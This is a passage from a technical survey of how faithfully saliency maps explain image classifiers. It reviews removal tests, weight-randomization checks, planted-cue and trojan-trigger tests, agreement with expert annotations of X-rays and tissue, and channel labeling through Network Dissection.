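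Whether a region is sufficient depends on the fill that replaces the rest of the image, though. Trędowicz and colleagues also applied SEAMS to ViT-S/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sweeping filters over it. Its average class probability was 0.93 with a blurred fill and 0.68 with a gray one. For a photograph of a spaniel, the same mask gave 0.93 with blur and 0.34 with gray. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the masks rely on the coarse context that remains visible in the blur. The unfamiliar gray may also have lowered the probability, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

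SEAMS also omits redundant evidence by design. In an image of a basket of strawberries, its mask covers only one or a few of them, because they are enough to preserve the output. The network may still use the others.

To test whether the masks suit only the network they were made for, Trędowicz and colleagues kept 10% of the pixels in 100 photographs, filled in the rest with ROAD's method, and ran both networks. The table gives the average probability of the class in percent:

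| Pixels kept | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask made for the same network | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| SEAMS mask made for the other network | 53.6 | 60.3 |
| Highest under integrated gradients | 47.1 | 28.3 |
| Scattered at random | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Box at the center | 17.4 | 13.5 |

On the transformer, random pixels did far better than those chosen by integrated gradients. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that ROAD's interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from evenly scattered pixels but not from a single box, which is why the box did worst. A random order is therefore not a fixed lower limit, because its score depends on how the kept pixels are arranged.

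In the first two rows, the transformer did about as well with masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny as with its own, although the two networks' masks overlapped little (IoU about 0.13). A high score can therefore mean that the kept pixels would help many classifiers, without showing that the tested network normally relies on them. But ConvNeXt-Tiny did clearly better with its own masks, so the test does measure something specific to that network.

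### Removing cells instead of pixels

Deleting pixels is a poor test for an intermediate-layer map. The map explains only the layers after its module, but the deletion also affects the layers before it, so a map that is right about the later layers may still score badly. In the fourth block of VGG-16, for example, deleting the 8-by-8-pixel patch at a bright cell's position removes less than 1% of the cell's receptive field.

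A better match is to set cells to zero at the module itself, brightest first, and draw the same curve. However, a feature map with most of its cells at zero is also unusual input for the later layers. A good result would show that the map ranks the module's cells well, but calling the image area under a bright cell the evidence would still require a pixel-level test.

### Removal measurements from 2026

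Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 38 hand signs. They computed Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on the 14 by 14 grid of the last stage. For 200 test images, they removed pixels into a blurred copy of the image or restored them from it, and included a random order for comparison:

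| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Both maps clearly beat the random order on both measures. The random order removes scattered pixels, which probably leaves the hand recognizable for longer than removing one compact area does, so it is easier to beat on deletion. It should be harder to beat on insertion, because scattered pixels soon suggest the whole picture. The insertion result is therefore the stronger evidence for the maps.

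Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on, but another of their measurements suggests that it is only part of that evidence. When they multiplied each image by its Grad-CAM map, the network's confidence fell by 54% on average, compared with 97% for Grad-CAM++. They attribute the larger drop to Grad-CAM++ removing parts of the hand and its surroundings that the network uses. But multiplying by a map also darkens the image, and a map with a smaller bright area darkens more of it, so part of each drop may occur because the darkened images are unlike those the network was trained on.

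Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, compared a new map with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on ConvNeXt-Base. The new method traces each channel of the last stage back to the pixels, rescaling the signal as it goes, and combines the resulting pictures using the classifier's weights. On photographs of birds from CUB, its deletion area was 0.164, against 0.409 for the best of the other three. On photographs of cats and dogs, it was 0.384 against 0.571. Its insertion areas were larger by 0.134 for the birds and 0.071 for the cats and dogs.

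These differences are large, but the method may not be their only cause. The last stage of ConvNeXt-Base has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so the three older methods remove broad, smooth areas. Shu's map ranks individual pixels and can remove fine edges all over the bird. Removing scattered pixels can improve a score by itself, as it did for the early-layer maps in *CAManim*. Shu does not report results for removing pixels in random order, which would show the size of this effect.

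The same map overlapped least of the four with the birds' outlines, with an IoU of 0.319 against 0.576 for Score-CAM. If the removal scores are right, the network relies on small parts of the bird, and a region that fills the whole outline includes much that the network does not need.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, searched for the order that gives the best insertion curve. They divided each image into 64 regions. The basic method, greedy search, starts with the fill, tries every remaining region at each step, and restores the one that helps most. Their own method, TRACE, first looks for a good starting set. It draws 32 random sets of eight regions, favors the regions that appear in the best of them when drawing the next 32, and does this for five rounds. Greedy search then orders the regions from there. For a ResNet-101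 and ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, the areas were:

| Order of regions | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain derivative | 0.466 | 0.375 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 |

The search wins partly because it tries thousands of masked images and keeps what scores well on them. Some of its success may come from combinations of regions and fill that happen to score well with this network. Still, the table shows how much an ordinary saliency map's score could be improved.

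There may also be no single best region to find, because different small regions can serve about equally well as evidence. On a vision transformer, Gu and colleagues searched for the best four regions and, separately, for the best six. On average, the top four of the six shared only 43% of their regions with the set of four. But after greedy search ranked the remaining regions, both starting sets gave nearly the same insertion area (0.868 and 0.870).

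### What beating a random order shows

A map that beats a random order on both curves contains some information about which pixels affect the output. It can still miss much of the evidence, as the duck example shows, and its pixel order can be far from the best one, as the comparison with search shows.

A saliency map can beat a random removal order without containing any information about the network. The fixed center spot from the localization tests would probably do so in many pictures, as would a hand-drawn outline of the signing hand. A stronger test compares the saliency map with maps made without the network, such as a center spot or an object outline, whose bright areas are similar in size and compactness. The sign-language study does not make this comparison, and its photographs were framed on the hand.

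The result also does not identify which feature within the region the network used. Ahmed and Syfullah's network reached 96.4% accuracy when the same people appeared in the training and test images, but a version trained without six of the signers reached only 85.2% on those six. They attribute the gap to features of familiar signers. Those features may also lie on the hand, so removing its pixels would remove both them and the shape of the sign.

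### Replacing trained weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing saliency maps by changing the network rather than the image. They argued that a map meant to explain a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random values, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time, and compared each new map with the original. They also randomised single layers and, in a separate test, trained networks on shuffled labels.

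Maps from the plain derivative and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps stayed nearly the same when the upper layers were randomised. This agrees with the finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. For integrated gradients and input times gradient, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the values.

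In 2020, Leon Sixt and colleagues found that several forms of LRP also depend little on the later layers, and explained why for rules that pass on only positive contributions. Suppose each of two units passes 60% of its relevance to one unit in the layer before and 40% to the other, the two units favoring different ones. If all relevance starts at the first unit, the split after one, two and three layers is

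0.6 / 0.4, then 0.52 / 0.48, then 0.504 / 0.496

Starting at the second unit gives the same numbers in reverse order. After three layers, the relevance barely depends on which class it came from. Relevance passes through fewer layers to reach a late module, so a map there can keep more of the difference between classes.

### Is the check sound?

Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task as well as the method. If a picture contains only the object, a trained and a random network may both respond to it, in which case a good method will produce similar maps for both. They designed simple tasks of their own, and found that some of the original conclusions appeared to come from the choice of task.

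Alexander Binder and colleagues raised two further problems in 2023. Any change in the map raises its score on the check, so a map of pure noise can score very well. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the activations below them intact. Channels with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so even a correct map should keep some of its pattern. They found that the check ranked methods differently from removal tests and concluded that it should not be used to rank methods.

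In 2024, Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs to the randomisation test. One averages maps over slightly altered inputs to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomised.

The objections weaken the check as a way to score maps, but it can still rule out some maps as explanations of the upper layers. If a map stays exactly the same whatever those layers compute, it cannot explain how they arrive at the class score, though a map that changes may still be wrong.

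### Randomizing above or below an intermediate module

An intermediate-layer map divides the network in two, so it matters which side loses its training. If one randomizes only the layers above the module, the activations stay the same and only the derivatives change. If one randomizes only the layers below it, the later layers still compute the same function but receive activations they have never seen. The formulas from the earlier sections predict what happens to each kind of map:

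| Map | Only layers above randomized | Only layers below randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations, Eigen-CAM | Identical | Changes |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Usually changes, but keeps some of its pattern | Changes |
| Sum of plain derivatives before average pooling and one linear layer | Uniform, as before | Identical |
| Edge detector applied to the image | Identical | Identical |

Only the first of these tests checks the map's connection to the class score, and it immediately shows that an Eigen-CAM map fails as an explanation of the class.

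For methods that use derivatives, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet shows how much of the pattern should survive. Suppose the linear layer's weights are now independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before any ReLU, the map's value at a cell is Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) / Z. Over many random draws, it has mean 0 and standard deviation

σ × ‖A(i, j)‖ / Z

where ‖A(i, j)‖ is the length of the list of activations at the cell. Cells with strong activations therefore remain the most prominent on average, whatever the class. If one cell has activations 6 and 8 and another has 0.6 and 0.8, the first is ten times as strong as the second for any weights at all.

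The sign is random, however, so after the ReLU each active cell is dark in half of the draws. Cells on the same object often have similar activations, so they tend to light up or go dark together. A method can therefore pass or fail on a single draw by luck, and the comparison should cover many draws.

Randomising only the layers below a module is a much weaker test. It changes almost any map built from activations, including their plain sum, so passing means little. The new map may also resemble the old one, because random filters respond to edges too. The test is more useful as a control for localisation. If the bright area still falls on the object when the lower layers are random, its position is not evidence that those layers learned to recognise the object.

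Ahmed and Syfullah randomized both the last stage and the classification layers, then computed Grad-CAM at the output of that stage. The map had bright areas on the hand before randomization and was nearly uniform afterward, which indicates that the original pattern depended on trained weights in these layers. But they randomized layers both before and after the point where they computed the map, so the new activations alone may have caused the change. A plain sum of activations might also have passed this test. Randomizing only the classification layers would have tested whether the map depends on how the network uses its features to score a class.

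Trędowicz and colleagues randomized every layer and ran SEAMS again on 100 photographs. The old and new masks had an IoU of only 0.04 and a correlation of 0.28. The correlation is hard to interpret on its own, because masks for two different trained networks correlated at 0.27. Repeated runs on the same trained network correlated at about 0.84, so randomness in the search does not explain the change. The masks depend on trained weights, but randomizing all layers at once cannot show which ones.

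## Tests with planted cues and expert annotations

Removal and randomization tests start with a trained classifier. In a planted-cue test, researchers instead choose a cue for a classifier to learn, so they know what a correct saliency map should highlight. They add the cue, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, to the training images of one class and train a network on the altered data. They then add the cue to new images, or remove it, to confirm that the network's answers depend on it. Finally, they compute saliency maps and check whether the maps highlight the cue.

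In comparisons with expert annotations, a doctor outlines the diseased area in an image, and researchers measure how well the saliency map matches the outline. These comparisons are easier to set up than tests with planted cues, but the results are harder to interpret because the researchers don't know whether the classifier uses the diseased area.

### Confirming that the classifier uses the cue

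A network that learns a planted cue may also use other evidence. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a photograph of the sky and every dog onto one of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network gave the expected answer for 97% of pictures showing sky or bamboo without an animal, so Adebayo and colleagues treated a map as correct if it placed all importance on the background.

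Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute this. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the backgrounds and also when shown only the animals. If a network can use either, a map that highlights the dog may correctly show what the network used.

Their own test makes the original content of the images useless as evidence:

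1. Take photographs of two bird species, keep each label with probability r, and swap it otherwise.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark, to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the result and measure its accuracy on new images altered in the same way.

Without the cue, no network's expected accuracy can exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the limit is 50%. On 200 test images, a network that did not use the cue would reach 60% by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. It would practically never reach 95%, so a network with that accuracy must be using the cue.

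A network may also use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The network can classify an image as negative because the top edge is empty, and a map that highlights that edge is correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues therefore count every area where a cue could have appeared as a correct area to highlight.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance more directly. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to another class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They considered the network reliant on the cue if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. A high switch rate shows that the cue can override the rest of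 the image, though the network may still use the rest as well.

### Cues with a known location

Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with random labels (r = 0.5). Each network got one of five cues: a watermark, a blurred periphery, a darkened center, a stripe with shifted colors or a stripe with random pixels. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they computed

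share on the cue = sum of |values| in the cue's area / sum of |values| in the whole image

The share of a map's importance that falls on the cue's area should be close to 1, while a uniform map scores only the share of the image that the area covers. SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average effect on the output across many combinations of present and absent pixels, scored best of five methods. It placed 69% of the importance on areas that covered 40% of the image on average. The maps thus contained information about the cue, but they put almost a third of the importance on pixels that could hardly have contributed to the accuracy.

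The methods usually found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. They also mostly failed to show how much a network relied on its cue. The share of saliency on the cue should have risen with accuracy during training, but it rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks.

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 methods with a mask of the background, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. A second mask was the first one multiplied by the same method's map for the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 with this mask, but this is weaker evidence because a method could match it just by being consistent. VarGrad, which measures how much the derivative varies between noisy copies of an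 image, scored 0.075 on the first mask and 0.98 on the second.

A harder test uses trojans, which are associations deliberately trained into a network so that a trigger produces a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained 12 of them into an ImageNet classifier. In four of them, the trigger was a 64-by-64-pixel patch. For instance, a smiley face made the network label 95.8% of images "bullfrog", and a green star made it classify wallets as orangutans 98.0% of the time. These success rates confirm that the network uses the patches.

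Casper and colleagues then applied 16 attribution methods from Captum to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 images with a patch. They measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true outline, and included a simple edge detector for comparison. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The plain derivative and four methods that alter the input did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

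The correlation is a strict measure, since a network may recognize the smiley by its eyes alone, and a map that marks only the eyes would score poorly. But the edge detector has no access to the network, so a saliency method that scores below it has still done badly. Occlusion may also have had an advantage because the cue was a compact patch, which a moving square can cover. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

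### Known importance for every part of the object

Planted cues show whether a method finds one dominant feature. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built *FunnyBirds* to test how a method ranks several. They rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, giving each species its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could then render any image again without one of these parts and record how far the class score fell. They had also included incomplete birds in the training data, which avoids the main objection to ordinary deletion tests, that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network.

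To score a map, they added up its values on each part and compared the order of the parts with the order of the score drops. If ρ is the rank correlation between the two, the result is

(1 + ρ) / 2

The correct order scores 1, and a random order scores 0.5 on average. If a map swaps the most and least important of the five parts but ranks the other three correctly, ρ is −0.6 and the score is 0.2.

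Hesse and colleagues examined 24 combinations of network and method. The methods tended to find the important areas, but all of them were weak at ranking the parts by importance. The researchers suggest that attribution maps may also be too simple to describe these networks. For example, two parts may matter only in combination, and then neither has an importance of its own.

Grad-CAM and RISE, which both give coarse maps, missed more of the relevant parts than other methods did. Hesse and colleagues suspect the cause is poor localization, since the parts are small. Methods that work with any network scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and their ranking changed from one network to another.

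None of these studies compared intermediate modules. Most of their maps were at the input level, and the Grad-CAM maps of Zhou, Booth and colleagues came from the last layer, where Grad-CAM gives the same result as CAM in a ResNet-34. It would be natural to repeat the tests at an intermediate module, because its grid is finer. A 64 by 64 pixel patch covers only about 2 by 2 cells in the last layer of a ResNet-50, but 8 by 8 cells where the grid is 28 by 28. It is not known whether the finer grid would help more than the noisier derivatives would hurt.

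*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), whose maps trace the influence of training images, planted a patch that a CIFAR-10 classifier could learn as a sign of "dog", then added the patch to test images of ships. When the patch was more common in the training data, the classifier mistook more of these ships for dogs, and more of the brightest 10% of pixels in the maps fell inside the patch. This is better evidence than one map that highlights the patch, because the maps changed along with the classifier's reliance on it.

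### False alarms

A method that always highlights tags would pass every test with a planted tag. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues therefore also computed maps for normal networks. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds, with or without a tag that gave away one class. They then measured the SSIM between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the test images contained the tag:

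| Images | Does the network rely on the tag? | Plain derivative | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Yes | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | No | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Yes | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | No | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Yes | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | No | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

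(SmoothGrad averages the derivative over noisy copies of the image.)

The maps of networks that ignored the tag resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the maps of networks that used it (the rows marked "yes"). For dogs, the plain derivative matched the ideal map better when the network did not use the tag. Some of this similarity may come from large dark areas that any two such maps share. Even so, a bright tag on one of these maps is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

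An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), also found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that mattered little. It compared maps between pairs of networks and pairs of images.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In all the tests so far, the researchers knew what to look for and had images that contained it. Someone inspecting a hospital's classifier may have neither advantage. If the images they examine don't contain the tag, the saliency maps can't highlight it.

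Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from normal networks, using images without the tag. For hand X-rays, the SSIM was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the methods give no clear warning of an unknown cue. By their own scale, values below 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so those maps did change. But a user usually has no normal network for comparison, and could not tell from a difference between two maps that a tag had caused it.

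*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds with a less pessimistic view. It proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some may detect the cue. However, detecting that something is wrong with a network is easier than naming the cue, so the two papers' conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

Two user studies tested how people interpret the maps. In the 2020 study, 54 participants said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With maps from the plain derivative, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected areas, but some still recommended the network.

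In the 2022 study, only some of the 200 participants were told about possible cues. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 3 for one that relied on a cue, whether or not participants had been told. The only group that clearly rejected the reliant network knew about the cue and used TCAV, a method that tests how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has named.

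Saliency maps can still help explain a failure that another test has already revealed. Gupta, Chakraborty and Rameshan (2023), in *Analysis of Learned Features and Framework for Potato Disease Detection*, examined classifiers that were about 90% accurate on leaf photographs from the same source as their training data but less than 50% accurate on photographs from other sources. In field photographs, only 13% of the highlighted area for early blight lay on the diseased spots. They concluded that the networks had learned the background. A new classifier that first locates the spots reached 85% accuracy on photographs from another source, which supports their explanation. The low overlap alone would have been weaker evidence, because the spots are small and the maps were coarse.

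*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looks for unknown cues across a whole dataset instead of one image at a time, and nobody has to outline the cues beforehand. It divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the average rankings of three networks with permutation tests, which check whether a difference is larger than random shuffling would produce. The method should work better for a tag that always sits in the same corner than for a watermark that moves around, because averaging by position would blur the watermark's signal.

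### Cues without a location

A saliency map can only show where something is. If every photograph of one class has a slight yellow tint, the evidence covers the whole image. A correct map would then be uniform, and viewers would not be able to tell from it that the tint was the evidence.

A blurred background is an intermediate case because it has a location but no visible object. Adebayo and colleagues found that all four methods struggled to reveal a model's reliance on the blur, even though they had highlighted tags and stripes. TCAV also struggled. Zhou, Booth and colleagues varied the strength of their cues and found that SHAP with watermarks was the only combination in which the share of attribution on the cue rose consistently with the cue's visibility. No method reliably found faint cues, which a person would be most likely to overlook.

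Casper and colleagues also trained four trojans that respond to a style, such as wood-grain texture across the whole picture, but they tested attribution methods only on patch trojans. The poor results therefore come from patches, the type of trigger that should suit saliency maps best.

### Chest X-rays

In a study published in 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues used seven methods to compute saliency maps for chest X-ray classifiers and measured how well the maps matched radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the conditions significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas and complicated shapes.

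Better classifiers might be expected to produce better maps. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested this with nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers on three datasets with annotated masks. If a mask contains K pixels, their main measure is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that fall inside it. A random order of pixels would score about the same as the share of the image that the mask covers, which makes the results easier to judge. The table gives the ranges for the convolutional networks, leaving out one that did not finish training properly on the first two datasets. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one:

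| Dataset | Average mask, share of image | Last-layer Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients at the pixels | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung infections (COVID-19) | 0.18 | 0.22–0.32 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.30 | 0.36–0.46 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.014 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.77–0.87 |

The maps were only moderately better than chance even for cats and dogs, and Grad-CAM was no better than chance for pneumothorax. Using larger networks made little difference. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons between sizes, and the largest network in a family came first in only 11 of them. In 31, a smaller one did as well or significantly better, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most effects were small.

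They suggest that the pneumothorax classifiers may rely on something outside the annotated area. This is possible, since many patients have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition and that a network could learn to recognize. Cedro and Chlebus also consider another explanation, the small size of the masks. The average mask contains 709 pixels, while one cell in the last layer of a ResNet corresponds to 1,024, so a final-layer map could not outline the annotated area even if the network used nothing else. The same mask would cover about 11 cells at a module with 28 by 28 cells, but the study did not test intermediate modules.

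### Prostate tissue

In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster replacement for occlusion in a system that detects prostate cancer on microscope slides. Their network is a VGG-16 that ends in max-pooling over the whole grid and one linear layer. They tested CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and a version of LRP on 87 biopsies from ten patients, and compared the maps with pathologists' outlines of the tumors, maps from occlusion, and the results of ROAD, the removal test that fills in missing pixels.

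HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists' outlines, and HiResCAM also agreed well with occlusion. In the removal test, all three CAM methods did better than occlusion and LRP. Krebs and colleagues adopted HiResCAM, which took 2.2 minutes per slide, compared with 27 for occlusion.

The agreement with the outlines is less informative than it seems. The network classifies small tiles of a slide, and the score is the share of a map's brightness that lies inside the outline. Any map of a tile entirely within the tumor scores 100%. The score therefore depends partly on which tiles contain bright areas, and less on where the brightness lies within a tile.

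Agreement with occlusion comes closer to testing what the classifier uses, because occlusion measures the classifier's own response. Krebs and colleagues chose occlusion as a reference because an earlier study had found that its maps highlight patterns pathologists recognize. But in their own removal test, occlusion was less faithful than the methods they compared with it. A method could therefore score lower for differing from occlusion where occlusion was wrong.

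One pathologist also examined the CAM and HiResCAM maps without seeing the occlusion maps. He judged that both methods found patterns typical of cancer but were sensitive to different ones, and that HiResCAM gave many more false positives. The two methods would have agreed at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, but here max-pooling passes the derivative only to the strongest cell in each channel, so HiResCAM leaves out the other cells that CAM includes. The study did not test intermediate modules, where structures smaller than a tumor might have been easier to see.

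### Why agreement with an expert does not settle the matter

An expert's outline shows where the disease is. Whether a map matches it depends on two separate things, what the classifier uses and whether the map is right about the classifier. Suppose an X-ray contains a lesion and a hospital tag:

| | Classifier uses the lesion | Classifier uses the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Map is right about the classifier | Lesion is bright, and the expert agrees | Tag is bright, and the expert disagrees |
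| Map is wrong about the classifier | Something else is bright, and the expert disagrees | Lesion may be bright, and the expert then agrees |

Earlier examples fit three of the four combinations. In the modified networks of Draelos and Carin, HiResCAM correctly showed that the networks used the lungs to predict some lung findings, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart. An expert would be right to reject the Grad-CAM map, but not the network. The map for the boat classifier correctly showed that it relied on water, which was a fault in the network. The bottom right combination is the most dangerous because nothing looks wrong. A method that responds to conspicuous structures could highlight a lesion that the network ignores, and the doctor would take this as confirmation.

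Agreement between a map and an expert's annotation is evidence that the classifier uses the lesion only if the map would probably have looked different had the classifier used the tag. Planted-cue tests measure whether maps differ in this way. In the 2022 study, the differences between networks that relied on the planted cue and normal networks were small, so such a difference can't be assumed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues similarly argue that comparisons with human judgment can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it is faithful.

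If researchers already suspect a cue, they can test it without a saliency map by comparing the classifier's predictions on the same images with and without the cue. For cues that nobody has thought of, Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend training a similar network that has to use a known cue, and checking that the chosen method finds that cue before applying the method to the real classifier. For an intermediate-layer map, this check should use the same module, since a method that works at the pixels or the last layer may not work at the layers in between.

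## Identifying the feature inside a highlighted region

Suppose a saliency map highlights the flank of an orange tabby cat, and removal tests confirm that the class score depends on this area. The classifier may be using the stripes, the fur color or the curve of the back. It may also be using the blanket behind the cat, which is visible at the edge of the region. A finer map from an earlier module could help separate the blanket from the cat, but not the stripes from the fur color, because both occupy the same pixels.

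Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, distinguish where a classifier found its evidence from what that evidence was. In their example, an age classifier's maps highlight the eyes in each of three portraits. Their own method traced the answer "3 to 7" to large irises and round eyes, "25 to 32" to more visible whites and eyebrows, and "over 60" largely to wrinkles.

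### Two classifiers with the same map

Two classifiers that use different features can even produce identical maps. Take a module with two channels, one that responds to stripes (activation t) and one that responds to orange (activation o). The cat's flank fills one cell, where both activations are 1, and both are 0 everywhere else. Classifier A computes its score from the stripes and classifier B from the color:

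| | Classifier A: S = 4t | Classifier B: S = 4o |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM on the flank | 4 | 4 |
| Drop in score when the flank's cell is occluded | 4 | 4 |
| Score for a gray tabby (t = 1, o = 0) | 4 | 0 |

Every threshold gives the same region for both classifiers, and both maps are correct. The difference appears only when the cat is gray.

HiResCAM loses the information that distinguishes A from B when it adds up the channels. Before this sum, the whole value of 4 is in the stripe channel for A and in the orange channel for B. Several methods therefore examine the channels separately, but they must first determine what each channel responds to.

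### Labeling channels with Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labeling of channels. They merged several datasets into a collection of images labeled with 1,197 concepts, including textures, materials, parts, objects, scenes and colors, and software assigned the color labels automatically. For each channel, the method takes these steps:

1. Record the channel's activation in every cell for every image.
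2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and keep the area above the threshold.
4. Compute the IoU between this area and each marked concept, adding up the overlaps and the combined areas over all images.
5. Label the channel with the best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

In AlexNet, colors and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, give counts for an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The first three columns of numbers count channels for which people had agreed on a description. The last gives the share of these channels for which people accepted the automatic label:

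| Layer | Channels with an agreed description | Colors and textures | Parts, objects and scenes | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 151 | 71% |

(The few remaining channels responded to materials.)

Bright areas are therefore more likely to reflect colors or textures at early modules and objects or parts at late ones. But depth alone does not show which kind of feature a bright area reflects, because the third layer had many channels of both kinds and even the fifth had 35 for colors and textures. The automatic labels were also least reliable in the first layer.

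Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are the right thing to label. They replaced the 256 feature maps of the fifth layer with random mixtures that contained the same information, and the number of different concepts that had a match fell by 80%. Individual channels therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures do.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes an IoU threshold of 0.04 as surprisingly low. If a channel marks 30 pixels and the fur covers 100, they need to share only 5 pixels to reach it, since 5/125 = 0.04. The threshold is low partly because a channel that marks 0.5% of all pixels cannot exceed an IoU of 0.05 with a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct.

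The same paper's other objection, which matters more for saliency maps, is that a match does not show whether the network needs the channel to recognize the concept. As with other maps of a module's own response, the comparison does not involve the class score.

A channel's label can also misdescribe what activates it. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, tested this with adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. One channel at the end of VGG-16 seemed to respond to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. Among adversarial images, it responded to various objects that the network mistook for birds, but not to actual birds that the network misclassified. Dong and colleagues conclude that such channels respond to patches that favor a class,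 whether or not the object is there. They had designed the images to fool VGG-16 and two other networks, so the responses of some late channels had to change. Still, the label "bird's head" did not describe what activated this channel in the adversarial images.

### Splitting a map by channel

Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation (CRP) connects channels to a particular prediction. It begins like layer-wise relevance propagation, but at the chosen module it sets the relevance of all channels except one to zero, then continues propagating relevance back to the pixels.

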